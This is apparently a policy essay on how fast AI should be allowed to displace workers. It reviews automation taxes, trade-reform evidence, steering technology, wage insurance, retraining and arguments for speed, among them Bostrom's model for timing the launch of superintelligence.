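Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to slow automation that does not depend on a queue. Displaced workers typically earn much less for a while, and then their earnings partly recover. They would like to borrow against their later income, but few lenders will lend to someone between jobs. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, because they weigh present against future income using the market interest rate, which reflects the choices of people who can save and borrow freely.

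Suppose a cashier's income drops to $25,000 when her shop automates and recovers to $36,000 after five years. If the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her income, as Beraja and Zorzi assume in their main calculations, a dollar today is worth 1.44 times as much to her as a dollar in five years, even before allowing for impatience. At 2 percent interest, a dollar today grows to $1.10 in five years. A change that costs her a dollar now and brings her $1.20 in five years therefore returns more than the market interest rate but leaves her worse off. Slower automation gives her more income in the years when she needs it most.

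A government that could identify everyone in the cashier's position and pay them enough to get by would have no reason to slow automation on these grounds. Beraja and Zorzi assume that the government can't fully do this, and show that a temporary tax on automation then makes sense even if the government does not care about inequality. In a simple version of their model, the tax can leave nobody worse off, provided the government also limits how many displaced workers move into other occupations, to support wages there.

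Their estimates of the size of the effect consider only a tax on automation investment. The calculation starts in 1980, when about 56 percent of American workers had routine jobs. Without the tax, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy stretches this to 22 years, with a tax that starts at about 5 percent, rises to around 7 percent over a decade and falls to almost nothing by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain as much as they would from a permanent 0.80 percent rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent, so the overall gain is 0.20 percent.

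That benefit is modest, but the alternative looks expensive. To help displaced workers as much through wage supplements, the government would have to pay each of them about $19,000 on average, or $1.1 trillion in total. In 2022 Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Counting only the cost of the supplements slightly favours taxing automation, because the tax also has costs, which other workers bear indirectly.

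It is unclear whether this argument is stronger or weaker for AI than for earlier machines. Beraja and Zorzi note that robots and automated tills tend to displace people with few savings, whereas AI that handles language tends to affect better-paid workers who can borrow more easily. A laid-off lawyer with a year's salary in the bank needs a slower transition less than a laid-off cashier does. But they also find that intervening helps more when wages in automated and other occupations diverge faster than they did in the American data. If AI moves much faster than industrial robots did, even the lawyer's savings may not last until her income recovers.

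### Temporary taxes and Colombia's tariffs

Lehr and Restrepo make a simpler case for gradualism. Workers leave disrupted jobs slowly and are poorer while they remain, so a policy that props up wages in those jobs helps people when they need it most. Lehr and Restrepo estimate from data on American workers since the mid-1980s that only 2.7 percent of those in jobs disrupted by automation moved to other work each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in those jobs after ten years, ignoring retirement.

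They derive a formula for the best tax on a technology at any moment:

τ = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> (*W*<sub>*x*</sub>/*m*) × (χ<sub>*x*</sub>/χ̄ − 1) × *e*<sub>*x*</sub>

The sum runs over groups of workers. *W*<sub>*x*</sub>/*m* is a group's total wages divided by what firms spend on the technology. The middle term is how much more an extra dollar is worth to that group than to the average person. The last term, *e*<sub>*x*</sub>, is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when firms use 1 percent more of the technology.

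For example, suppose data-entry clerks together earn twice what firms spend on software to replace them, an extra dollar is worth 20 percent more to a clerk than to the average person, and each 1 percent increase in the use of the software lowers clerks' wages by 0.2 percent. The clerks then add 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. Twenty years later, many clerks have found other work or retired, and firms spend far more on the software. If clerks' wages are now only a quarter of that spending, and nothing else has changed, their contribution to the tax falls to 1 point.

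Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best initial tax on automating routine American jobs is 7 to 16 percent. The tax is highest if workers live paycheck to paycheck and lowest if they can borrow and share risks. Without a tax, automation makes disrupted workers 1 to 3 percent worse off and everyone else 8 percent better off. The best tax improves disrupted workers' outcomes by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points. If workers can save, the best policy delays almost all automation for about five years. This works much like announcing the technology well in advance, because people can save and start looking for other work before their wages fall.

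This argument supports taxing the use of a technology but not slowing its invention. A small tax mainly discourages firms that would barely benefit from automating, and it raises money that the government can return to households. Slower technological progress delays even the firms that would benefit enormously, and it raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if automation technology had advanced 50 percent more slowly, Americans would have been 0.42 percent worse off overall, even with no automation tax in place. The model therefore supports influencing how quickly firms replace staff, but limits on training more capable AI would need a different argument.

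The same formula applies to economic reforms, and Lehr and Restrepo use it to judge Colombia's trade liberalization, one of the most abrupt. Until 1990 Colombia protected its manufacturers with tariffs that averaged 40 percent, and other charges and barriers took the effective rate as high as 75 percent. President César Gaviria's government planned to remove this protection gradually. But officials worried that firms would not bother to restructure if they had plenty of time, and that opponents might halt the reform partway. So the government made nearly all the cuts by 1992, bringing the effective rate for most manufactured goods down to about 25 percent. Imports rose from 10 percent of national income in 1989 to 15 percent in 1993.

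Lehr and Restrepo conclude that tariffs fell too fast. They estimate that about 3 percent of workers left the newly exposed industries each year. At that rate, the best policy would still have cut tariffs sharply at once, but only to 6 to 14 percent above their eventual level, and then reduced the excess to between 1 and 5 percent by 2020. The actual speed would have been right only if about 20 percent of workers could have left those industries each year.

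In their calculations, the reform made disrupted workers, who were 3.4 percent of the workforce, 10 to 12 percent worse off and everyone else 2.4 percent better off. A gradual reform would have reduced the disrupted workers' losses by 1 to 2 percentage points but left everyone else 0.1 to 0.2 percent worse off than the faster reform did. About 28 people would have lost that small amount for each person who benefited, so the case for a gradual reform depends on giving extra weight to large individual losses.

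Nobody observed the gradual version, and the model leaves out lobbying, which worried Gaviria's government. A thirty-year schedule gives protected industries thirty years to lobby for an exemption. A temporary tax on AI would face the same problem, and some of the professions it protected would have much more political influence than Colombian shoemakers.

### Taxing automation to redistribute income

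Other economists would tax automation mainly because it makes incomes less equal. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, find that cheaper automation could cause a massive rise in inequality under the current American tax system. They recommend taxing robots only until today's routine workers, who can no longer move to other occupations, have retired.

The tax is temporary, as in *Optimal Gradualism*, but it slows automation to keep workers' wages up until they retire, not to give them time to adjust. Existing workers in this model never retrain, while younger people choose other occupations from the start. On this reasoning, the right length for a slowdown depends on the ages of an occupation's workers. If most translators were over 55, ten years of protection might be enough, but if most were 30, it would have to last for decades.

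Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* also derives a tax on robots from how robots affect the distribution of income. It finds that the best tax may shrink as automation deepens, even though inequality is rising. Lehr and Restrepo's formula suggests one possible reason. When machines already do most of the work in an occupation, the wages left to protect are small compared with what firms spend on the machines, so a tax would disrupt a lot of production to help few people. Costinot and Werning also find that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government has only limited taxes to deal with its effects.

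Automation taxes therefore seem suited to the early years of a transition to very capable AI. If machines eventually did almost all human work, as Bostrom and colleagues imagine, a tax that supported the few remaining wages would do little for most people. A government that wanted to distribute income more fairly would have to share the income from the machines instead. This objection is weaker against the retraining and borrowing arguments because they concern waste rather than inequality, but they apply only while people are still moving between jobs.

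### When firms cannot easily rebuild their teams

All these models assume that the economy reaches much the same end state whether the transition is fast or slow. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, describe how it could get stuck in a worse one. They consider a region where law offices, accountants and design studios all use AI already. Each firm can either keep a full team of specialists to work with the AI, or replace part of the team with AI and pay a distant supplier for each use. A firm with a full team keeps more of each dollar of sales, but it has to pay salaries even when business is slow.

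Suppose a full team costs a firm $50,000 a year more in wages than a reduced one and lets it keep 20 cents more of every dollar of sales. If all the firms in town have full teams, each sells $262,500 a year, so a full team brings in an extra $52,500 and is worth keeping. If all the firms cut their teams, each firm's sales fall by $25,000 to $237,500, because workers used to spend half their pay on local services. A full team would then bring in only an extra $47,500, so no firm would gain by rehiring on its own. Both situations are stable, but every firm earns more when they all keep their teams.

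In this example, the town can reach either outcome if half the firms start with full teams. Firms' expectations then matter as much as the technology's capabilities, and expectations matter more when firms can reorganise often. If firms discount the future at 4 percent a year and can reorganise once a decade on average, expectations can decide the outcome when between 14 and 86 percent of them have full teams. If they can reorganise every year, the range is 2 to 98 percent. These figures come from a version of the model in which reorganising is free, and switching costs would narrow the range. But they suggest that a rumour of mass layoffs could do more damage in an economy where firms can change their staffing quickly.

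Rebuilding a team is expensive because the firm has to recruit and train people and re-establish shared routines. Banerjee and Wang work out what a government should do when both outcomes are possible. If enough teams survive, it should have firms rebuild at every opportunity, even if the next team initially costs more than it brings in, because each new payroll makes the following team more worthwhile. If very few survive, it may be best to let automation finish. Between these points, when switching is costly enough, the government should just preserve the teams that exist. Delay can therefore make a recovery no longer worth paying for.

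The proposed remedy costs the public nothing. If *x* is the share of firms with full teams, and the government wants to give them an advantage of *s*, each automated firm pays *xs* and each firm with a full team receives (1 − *x*)*s*. The payments balance exactly, and they stop once every firm has a full team again.

Whether the trap lasts depends largely on how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. If the workers in the example soon replaced half their lost pay and spent it in town as before, sales would fall only to $250,000, and a full team would exactly pay for itself. If they replaced more than half, firms would start rehiring on their own and the trap would disappear. Levy Yeyati's queue makes such a quick recovery less likely in a fast transition, so the two problems could reinforce each other, though neither model includes both.

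Banerjee and Wang offer a theory without estimates for any real economy, and their welfare measure leaves out the AI supplier. Leaving out the supplier is reasonable for a single town, since fees paid to a distant company leave the local economy. For the United States, where many of the suppliers are based, part of the money would come back as wages, taxes and dividends. If AI becomes so good that a full team adds almost nothing to a firm's margin, automation is the only stable outcome and there is nothing to gain by rebuilding.

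### Jobs to move to

The models in which slowing down helps people change jobs all assume that AI leaves plenty of work for people. In Levy Yeyati's main case, AI never takes over 65 percent of labour tasks. Beraja and Zorzi's model leaves about 46 percent of occupations untouched, and Lehr and Restrepo's study of routine jobs leaves 72 percent of employment undisrupted. If AI later did most of this work too, a clerk who had spent two years retraining would need to retrain again, and extra time would mainly postpone her loss. A ten-year delay could still get a 57-year-old to retirement, but a 27-year-old would have thirty working years left when it ended.

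The case for slowing displacement also depends on governments being bad at getting help directly to the workers who need it. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of pay that American workers lost to Chinese competition. In their calculations, a temporary tax on the technology helps disrupted workers more effectively than broader programmes, because most people eligible for those programmes have lost nothing. This objection to broader programmes weakens as displacement spreads. If AI disrupted half the workforce instead of a few percent, a programme open to everyone would waste much less money on people who didn't need it.

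Even with perfect compensation, the retraining queue would remain. A generous income would let the clerk wait three years without losing her home, and if it required her to keep training, she might be less likely to give up. But it would not create more places on the course, and each new layoff would still lengthen the wait for everybody else. The argument for slowing displacement is therefore strongest where AI threatens a large minority of jobs within a few years, the remaining jobs will last, and colleges and employers cannot expand in time.

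## The view that people should be cushioned and technology steered

Slowing displacement also delays the income that could pay for helping displaced workers. Many economists would therefore leave the speed of AI alone and rely on cushioning people and steering technology.

### Why delay looks wasteful

The argument rests on a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain from it could compensate everyone who loses and still be better off. Suppose AI would bring consumers and shareholders $600 billion a year and cost four million workers $40,000 a year each, or $160 billion in total. The winners could cover the whole loss and keep $440 billion. If the government delayed the technology for a year, workers would avoid the $160 billion loss, but consumers and shareholders would forgo $600 billion.

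Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) give a formal version in *Steering Technological Progress*. They imagine a planner who can move money between people at no cost. She picks whatever technology produces the most, regardless of who gains or loses income from it. She then redistributes income until θ<sub>*i*</sub>*u*′<sub>*i*</sub>(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the same for everyone, where *u*′<sub>*i*</sub>(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the value of an extra dollar to person *i* and θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight she gives to that person's welfare.

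In practice, governments lose some of the money they transfer, because taxes discourage work and investment and benefits cost money to administer. A change also passes the test if the winners could compensate the losers but don't, which leaves the four million workers a total of $160 billion a year poorer.

### "We Must Act Now"

The four-sentence statement of July 2026, organised by Korinek and three other economists, is the best-known appeal for this approach. Its signatories want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people. In its release, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab likewise called for preparation rather than a slowdown, though some headlines suggested otherwise. Despite its title, Al Jundi's *More Than 200 Global Experts Urge Governments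 to Slow AI Disruption* described an appeal for governments to speed up their own policymaking.

Within days, the number of signatories grew from just over 200 to nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They included Paul Krugman on the left, Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right, and former officials such as Gina Raimondo, US commerce secretary under President Biden. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'We are driving in the fog'* that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

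The organisers won such wide support partly by keeping the text vague. The many economists who signed take the danger seriously and want governments to prepare, but they don't necessarily agree on any tax or programme, or oppose slowing AI development. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed both this letter and a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a comment quoted in KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), he asked for "collective, democratic choices" in place of market forces.

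John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and signatory, replied that AI already has a direction, because companies are trying to build general AI that would displace people from meaningful work. That is a reason to want a different direction, but it doesn't address Cochrane's doubt that officials could find a better one.

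### When steering beats redistribution

Steering makes sense if compensation is expensive to deliver. Suppose a country can develop one of two kinds of AI. One replaces workers and gives the country an income of $110 billion, of which workers get $50 billion and owners $60 billion. The other assists workers and gives the country $104 billion, of which workers get $60 billion and owners $44 billion. If transfers cost nothing, the country should choose the AI that replaces workers, since owners could give workers $10 billion and still have $50 billion, more than the $44 billion they would get from the other AI.

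But if only half of each dollar taken from owners reaches workers, owners have to give up $20 billion to deliver the same $10 billion. That leaves them with $40 billion, so they would be better off with the AI that assists staff, and workers would be no worse off. In this example, steering is the better policy whenever less than 62.5 cents of each dollar reaches workers.

The 2026 version of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper reaches the same conclusion in general terms: steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient. They also find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering first rise, then fall as the best policy shifts towards redistribution. If wages made up only $2 billion of a $500 billion economy, for example, doubling them would help workers less than redistributing 1 percent of the rest to them. Once labour has lost enough value, steering would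 increasingly aim at human well-being instead of workers' productivity.

Steering AI to help workers is hard because its effect on them isn't always obvious. Some cases look clear, such as navigation software, which lets people who don't know a city work as drivers there, and self-driving cars, which replace drivers. Others are less obvious. If every packing machine needs one operator, cheaper machines can create jobs for more operators, whereas software that lets one operator run two machines may halve the number needed. Korinek and Stiglitz found that in economies where machines and workers depend heavily on each other, a planner who wants higher wages may do better to improve the machines than to make each worker more productive.

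The effect on jobs also depends on customer demand. Stanford's *What should governments do about AI and jobs?* (2026) describes a call centre where AI suggested replies to staff and raised their productivity by 14 percent on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced and weakest performers. The signatories hope for this kind of AI, which complements workers. But if the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs about 12 percent fewer people, so the software may still displace some of them.

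Measuring which jobs are exposed to AI is also hard. Lichtenberg describes a comparison of five such measures by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. The measures differed most on jobs that people often consider at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. A tax on AI that replaces workers would need a legal definition of replacement, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their software as an assistant. Lower taxes on wages would avoid this problem because they make it cheaper to employ people without requiring officials to classify technology.

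Steering might not always reduce output. When workers have bargaining power, firms may choose technology that makes workers easier to replace, even if it is less productive, because they can then pay lower wages. A government that discouraged this could raise both output and wages.

### Choosing what AI is for

In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) apply the idea of steering technology to government policy in Britain and the EU. Writing for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning British think tank, they argue that European governments have concentrated on growing the AI industry and avoiding specific dangers, but have thought too little about what AI should be used for. They call their alternative "AI directionism".

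In earlier IPPR research, 85 percent of AI applications aimed at general improvements in how organisations work, and only 15 percent at specific problems in particular sectors. Powell and Jung want governments to use their purchasing power to increase the share aimed at specific problems. For example, a health service could pay a supplier for reducing hospital admissions rather than for software licences. Governments could also create markets by law, as Britain did when it required carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles.

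Some supporters of this view recommend changing taxes and subsidies to reward firms that raise productivity without cutting jobs. They also recommend expanding occupations where machines are less likely to replace people, such as care and mental health. They acknowledge that AI that assists workers may make their jobs more intense without raising their pay, so they want workers to have a say in how firms use it.

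These proposals would probably make AI more useful to the public, but little of the evidence for them concerns turbulence. The 85 percent figure shows that companies mostly sell general-purpose tools, but it doesn't show that those tools displace more people than specialised ones would. Powell and Jung also argue that if people see the risks of AI but few benefits, they may demand bans on data centres or on AI itself, so governments that want rapid progress have a reason to steer AI.

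Steering technology can also mean slowing it. In 2025 Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls such laws "brakes" on automation and distinguishes them from brakes on AI in general, since a college could still give its teachers AI tools. But the law would still delay, possibly permanently, a college that wanted to replace its teachers.

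### Wage insurance

Cushioning has a longer record than steering, but it has to account for large differences in how job loss affects people. Using a 2016 survey, *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) estimates that displaced American workers earned 18 percent less on average than they would have otherwise, but that 42 percent of them earned more. The second figure assumes that workers who kept their jobs would have stayed at the same rank in the earnings distribution, though people move up and down in ordinary years too. Even so, the estimate suggests that paying every displaced worker the same amount would waste a lot of money.

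Wage insurance pays people in proportion to the wages they have lost. The American scheme, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, covered workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs to foreign competition and took lower-paid ones. They could receive half the difference in pay for up to two years, so someone who went from $40,000 to $32,000 would get $4,000 a year. Younger workers could not get wage insurance, but they could get extended unemployment benefits if they trained.

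*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses this age limit to measure the effect. It compares people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under, using data on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could reduce employment among the older group. To account for this, the paper makes the same comparison at firms whose applications for assistance the government had rejected.

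In the first two years, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments, than those who just missed the age limit, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people had settled for worse jobs, and calculated that the extra taxes and the savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost.

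The size of the effect depends partly on the correction for disability benefits. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a summary of the study, charts a difference of about $10,000 at the approved firms before the correction. That would still be a large benefit from a scheme that pays for itself.

Earlier trials abroad were less encouraging, probably because of their rules. A Canadian experiment offered randomly chosen workers in five cities 75 percent of their lost earnings for two years, but only if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few workers claimed it, and the effects were modest. In the American scheme, more than 40 percent of eligible workers who found a new job took longer than 26 weeks, so a similar deadline would have excluded many of them. Germany paid half the loss in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but workers had to apply before starting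 the new job. Researchers tested the effect of telling people about the scheme, but so few more joined that the results were too imprecise to show much.

Wage insurance therefore seems to work when it is easy to claim, at least for people around 50 and on a small scale. It did not make people more likely to change industries, although its supporters had hoped it would. A bookkeeper might take another bookkeeping job at lower pay and then lose that one to AI too. And if everyone displaced by AI had wage insurance, some would find work faster only by taking jobs that others would otherwise have got.

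### Retraining and unemployment benefits

The rest of Trade Adjustment Assistance combined training with longer unemployment benefits, and researchers disagree about whether it worked. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), the government's main evaluation, compared participants with similar unemployed workers. Participants earned less in the first two years, while many were studying, and still did not earn more than the others after four. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* argued that Congress should end the programme because three earlier evaluations had also found it ineffective.

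But participants may already have had worse prospects, because foreign competition was shrinking their industries. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem by comparing workers whose applications went to lenient and strict government investigators. Cases were assigned almost at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Approval raised workers' total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. This method is more convincing than matching, and the results suggest that retraining helped people through a difficult decade without permanently raising their pay. In a smaller study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) concluded that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects.

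The best results come from sectoral training, in which colleges or charities work with employers to prepare people for specific jobs in growing industries. Lawrence Katz and colleagues' review of randomised trials, *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent. But these programmes selected applicants carefully and mainly trained low-paid workers, not people who had lost good careers. They also depend on knowing which jobs will last, which is hard to predict. For example, a two-year course in medical coding would have seemed sensible in 2020 but seems less so now.

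Longer unemployment benefits give people time to retrain or look for a suitable job, but people may search less hard while receiving them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended benefits to as much as 99 weeks. Jesse Rothstein estimated in *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession* (2011) that this raised the unemployment rate by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of that increase came from people who kept looking for work instead of giving up, which is what a government would want if it mainly feared that people would leave the workforce permanently.

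### Systems that could fail under pressure

Good schemes can still break down when too many people need them at once. In March 2020, new American unemployment claims rose from about 200,000 a week to about six million within a month. State websites crashed, and many people waited months for their money. Because old state computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's wages, Congress added a flat $600 a week, which gave most recipients more than they had earned. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. Yet the benefits and stimulus payments together were large enough that poverty fell in 2020 on the government's broader measure, which counts such help as income.

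AI would probably strain the system more by how long people needed help than by how many claimed at once. On the faster of Levy Yeyati's two paths, nearly 9 percent of workers lose their jobs in the worst year. In the United States that would be about 15 million people, or just under 300,000 a week, which would roughly double the normal number of claims but remain far below the 2020 peak. Most states pay ordinary benefits for no more than 26 weeks, however, and people could wait years for retraining.

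Paying for several years of support might also become harder, because governments rely heavily on wage taxes. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent. With $60 billion in wages and $40 billion in profits, it collects $24 billion. If AI raises total income by 10 percent but wages fall to $40 billion, revenue drops to $22.5 billion just as more people need support. If AI instead doubles total income with the same fall in wages, revenue rises to $36 billion. The loss of wage taxes is therefore most dangerous when AI displaces many people without adding much to output, or when the profits go to companies abroad.

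In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that governments rely more on consumption taxes when AI begins to replace labour, since owners of AI companies also spend money. This could stop working if AI systems eventually produced most output and used much of it to expand themselves, leaving human consumption a small part of the economy. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems directly. A high tax would raise more revenue now but slow the systems' growth and so reduce revenue later.

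Powell and Jung recommend higher taxes on capital in the longer term, and public funds that own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. If a fund buys a broad enough range of shares, the government does not need to guess which companies will profit.

### What money does not replace

Even generous compensation doesn't make up for every loss. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek points out that work also gives people identity, meaning, status and social contact. SRDC's *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* describes focus groups from the Canadian wage insurance trial, in which workers saw the payments as an attractive cushion, but losing their jobs had devastated them personally as well as financially. Hyman and colleagues cite research linking displacement to higher death rates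 and to worse education for workers' children.

Money would reduce the part of this harm that comes from lost income. The rest is a reason to favour wage insurance over benefits paid only to people out of work, and to steer technology as well as cushion people. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that firms give too little weight to job satisfaction because markets don't price it properly, and that governments should consider it when deciding which technologies to encourage.

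### Promising compensation and paying it

Supporters of gradualism reply that governments promise compensation far more often than they pay it, while a slower transition protects workers even if legislators later forget them. Their best evidence is that Trade Adjustment Assistance replaced little of the pay that workers lost to Chinese competition. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers. The programme had never covered people who lost their jobs to technology alone, though The Century Foundation proposed including them. At a Hoover Institution panel in March 2026, Raimondo said of the three or four million people who lost manufacturing jobs in the 1990s and 2000s that "we are still paying the price for that".

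But slowing down requires political commitment too. A government unwilling to tax AI companies to help displaced workers may also be unwilling to restrain those companies for years, and firms would lobby against a tax on automation just as they would against any other tax. Some compensation has also lasted. Brookings gives Social Security and Medicare as examples of political bargains that survived changes of government. Both help almost everyone eventually, whereas trade assistance helped a small group with few votes. If AI threatened a third of all jobs, including those of many lawyers and managers, compensation would have much stronger political support.

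Governments could also make payments harder to abandon by arranging them before the losses occur. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told another Hoover panel that governments should decide in advance what to do if unemployment rose quickly or workers' share of income fell. Benefits could automatically last longer when unemployment passes a set level, without a new vote during the crisis. Korinek suggests a "Seed Universal Income", a payment to everyone that could start small and would grow automatically with non-labour income. A later parliament could still cancel it, but would have to take money from people already receiving it.

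## The view that speed matters more

Some people think that limiting turbulence would do more harm than good if it slowed AI. They accept that fast change hurts people, but argue that delay also hurts people, such as those who die before a new medicine arrives, and that these victims get less attention because they never find out what they missed. They also point out that a richer country can more easily afford to compensate people harmed by change. Many also fear that a country that slowed down would lose its lead to a rival.

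### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose a country has an income of $50,000 per person, and a delay stops all growth for two years before growth resumes at its old rate. Suppose also that the delay prevents no losses and teaches nobody anything. At 2 percent growth, income per person after 20 years would be about $71,400 instead of $74,300, a loss of 3.9 percent. At 10 percent growth, it would be about $278,000 instead of $336,400, a loss of 17.4 percent, or $58,400 a year, which is more than the starting income.

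In practice, other kinds of growth would continue during a delay to AI. If the country would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, delaying AI by two years would cost 14 percent of later income. The cost would be much lower if AI added less to growth. Furman, in *Regulating AI*, cites 2024 estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 1 percentage point to yearly productivity growth. If AI raised income growth by the same amount, a two-year delay would cost 0.2 to 1.9 percent of later income.

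The size of the loss also depends on whether AI keeps raising growth or gives the economy a single boost. If AI raised income by 20 percent once, a two-year delay would cost a total of 40 percent of one year's income, and the country would then catch up. If AI made growth permanently faster, the delayed country would stay behind.

Large economic gains would also make it easier to pay for cushioning people against disruption. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that the world economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold before 5 percent of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year. That would take about two centuries at 2 percent growth but only 41 to 45 years at 10 percent. Supporters of a generous universal basic income therefore have a reason to want fast growth, though growth alone doesn't make governments share the money.

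Even the case for slowing displacement partly supports this view. In Levy Yeyati's model, faster adoption is better when the productivity gains are large, and the model may overstate the harm done by speed because it assigns no value to the time people spend waiting to retrain.

The medical argument for speed is that delaying AI would also delay treatments that could save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 124 million in two years. AI could prevent only some of these deaths, and new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. But if AI medicine would prevent one in a hundred, a two-year delay would lead to about 1.2 million more deaths. Job displacement can also shorten lives, so a fair comparison would subtract any deaths that a calmer transition prevented. Both the number of deaths caused by delay and the number prevented by a calmer transition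 are very uncertain.

### Growth through destruction

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave a more general reason to tolerate upheaval. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that economies grow mainly through "creative destruction", in which new products and methods drive out old ones. On this view, a government that protects existing firms and jobs from new technology also slows the process that makes people richer.

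Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned this idea into a mathematical model in 1992. In the model, firms do research hoping to invent a better product than the current leader's. The winner earns monopoly profits until another firm overtakes it. If each invention raises productivity by 10 percent and a new one arrives every five years on average, the economy grows by about 2 percent a year and a typical leader lasts five years. If inventions arrive every year, growth rises to about 10 percent, but a typical leader lasts only one year. Growth and turnover rise together because the rate of invention determines both.

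Aghion and Howitt showed that an economy could innovate either too much or too little, so the model doesn't imply that faster is always better. Suppose a firm invents a slightly better product and earns $100 million a year, $90 million of which its rival used to earn. The firm has a strong incentive to do the research, though most of its profit comes at the rival's expense. But firms also ignore the benefit to later inventors who build on their work, which can lead them to do too little research. In a 1994 paper, Aghion and Howitt found that faster growth could raise unemployment, because jobs don't last as long, or lower it, because employers expect higher profits from creating new jobs.

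The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Aghion and Howitt, asks why growth continued after the Industrial Revolution when earlier bursts of invention had died out. He thinks it was partly because people came to understand why their techniques worked, which made the techniques easier to improve. He also thinks societies had to be open to new ideas, despite resistance from people whose livelihoods those ideas threatened.

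*AI and the Economy* (2026) expects AI to follow this pattern, with short-run pains and larger long-run gains. It argues that societies have repeatedly accepted temporary disruption because the eventual gains in living standards far exceeded the losses. But many of the people who lost their livelihoods never accepted the disruption, and the eventual gains don't show that a slower change would have been worse.

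Creative destruction is therefore a better argument against blocking AI than against gradualism, which still lets new methods replace old ones. But slowing the use of a technology can also slow invention. If a policy delays an inventor's profits by five years, and investors discount the future at 10 percent a year, those profits are worth 38 percent less when the inventor decides whether to start. Some inventors won't start, so a temporary tax meant only to delay automation could also prevent some inventions.

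### The interests of people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most radical case for speed. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do, because without it everyone now alive will die fairly soon.

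His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average before an accident or something else kills them. If it goes badly, everybody dies at once. Let *x* be the probability that it goes badly. Launching superintelligence now raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 percent.

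This compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want to slow down would rather wait until superintelligence is safer, so Bostrom also asks how long a wait would be worthwhile. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a success, 1/1,400. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

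(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

For example, if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch when it reaches about 18.6 percent. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about as many people would die while waiting. The formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 25% a year | 90% a year |
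|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 0.7 years |
| 20% | none | 0.7 years | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 6.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 8.1 years | 1.9 years |

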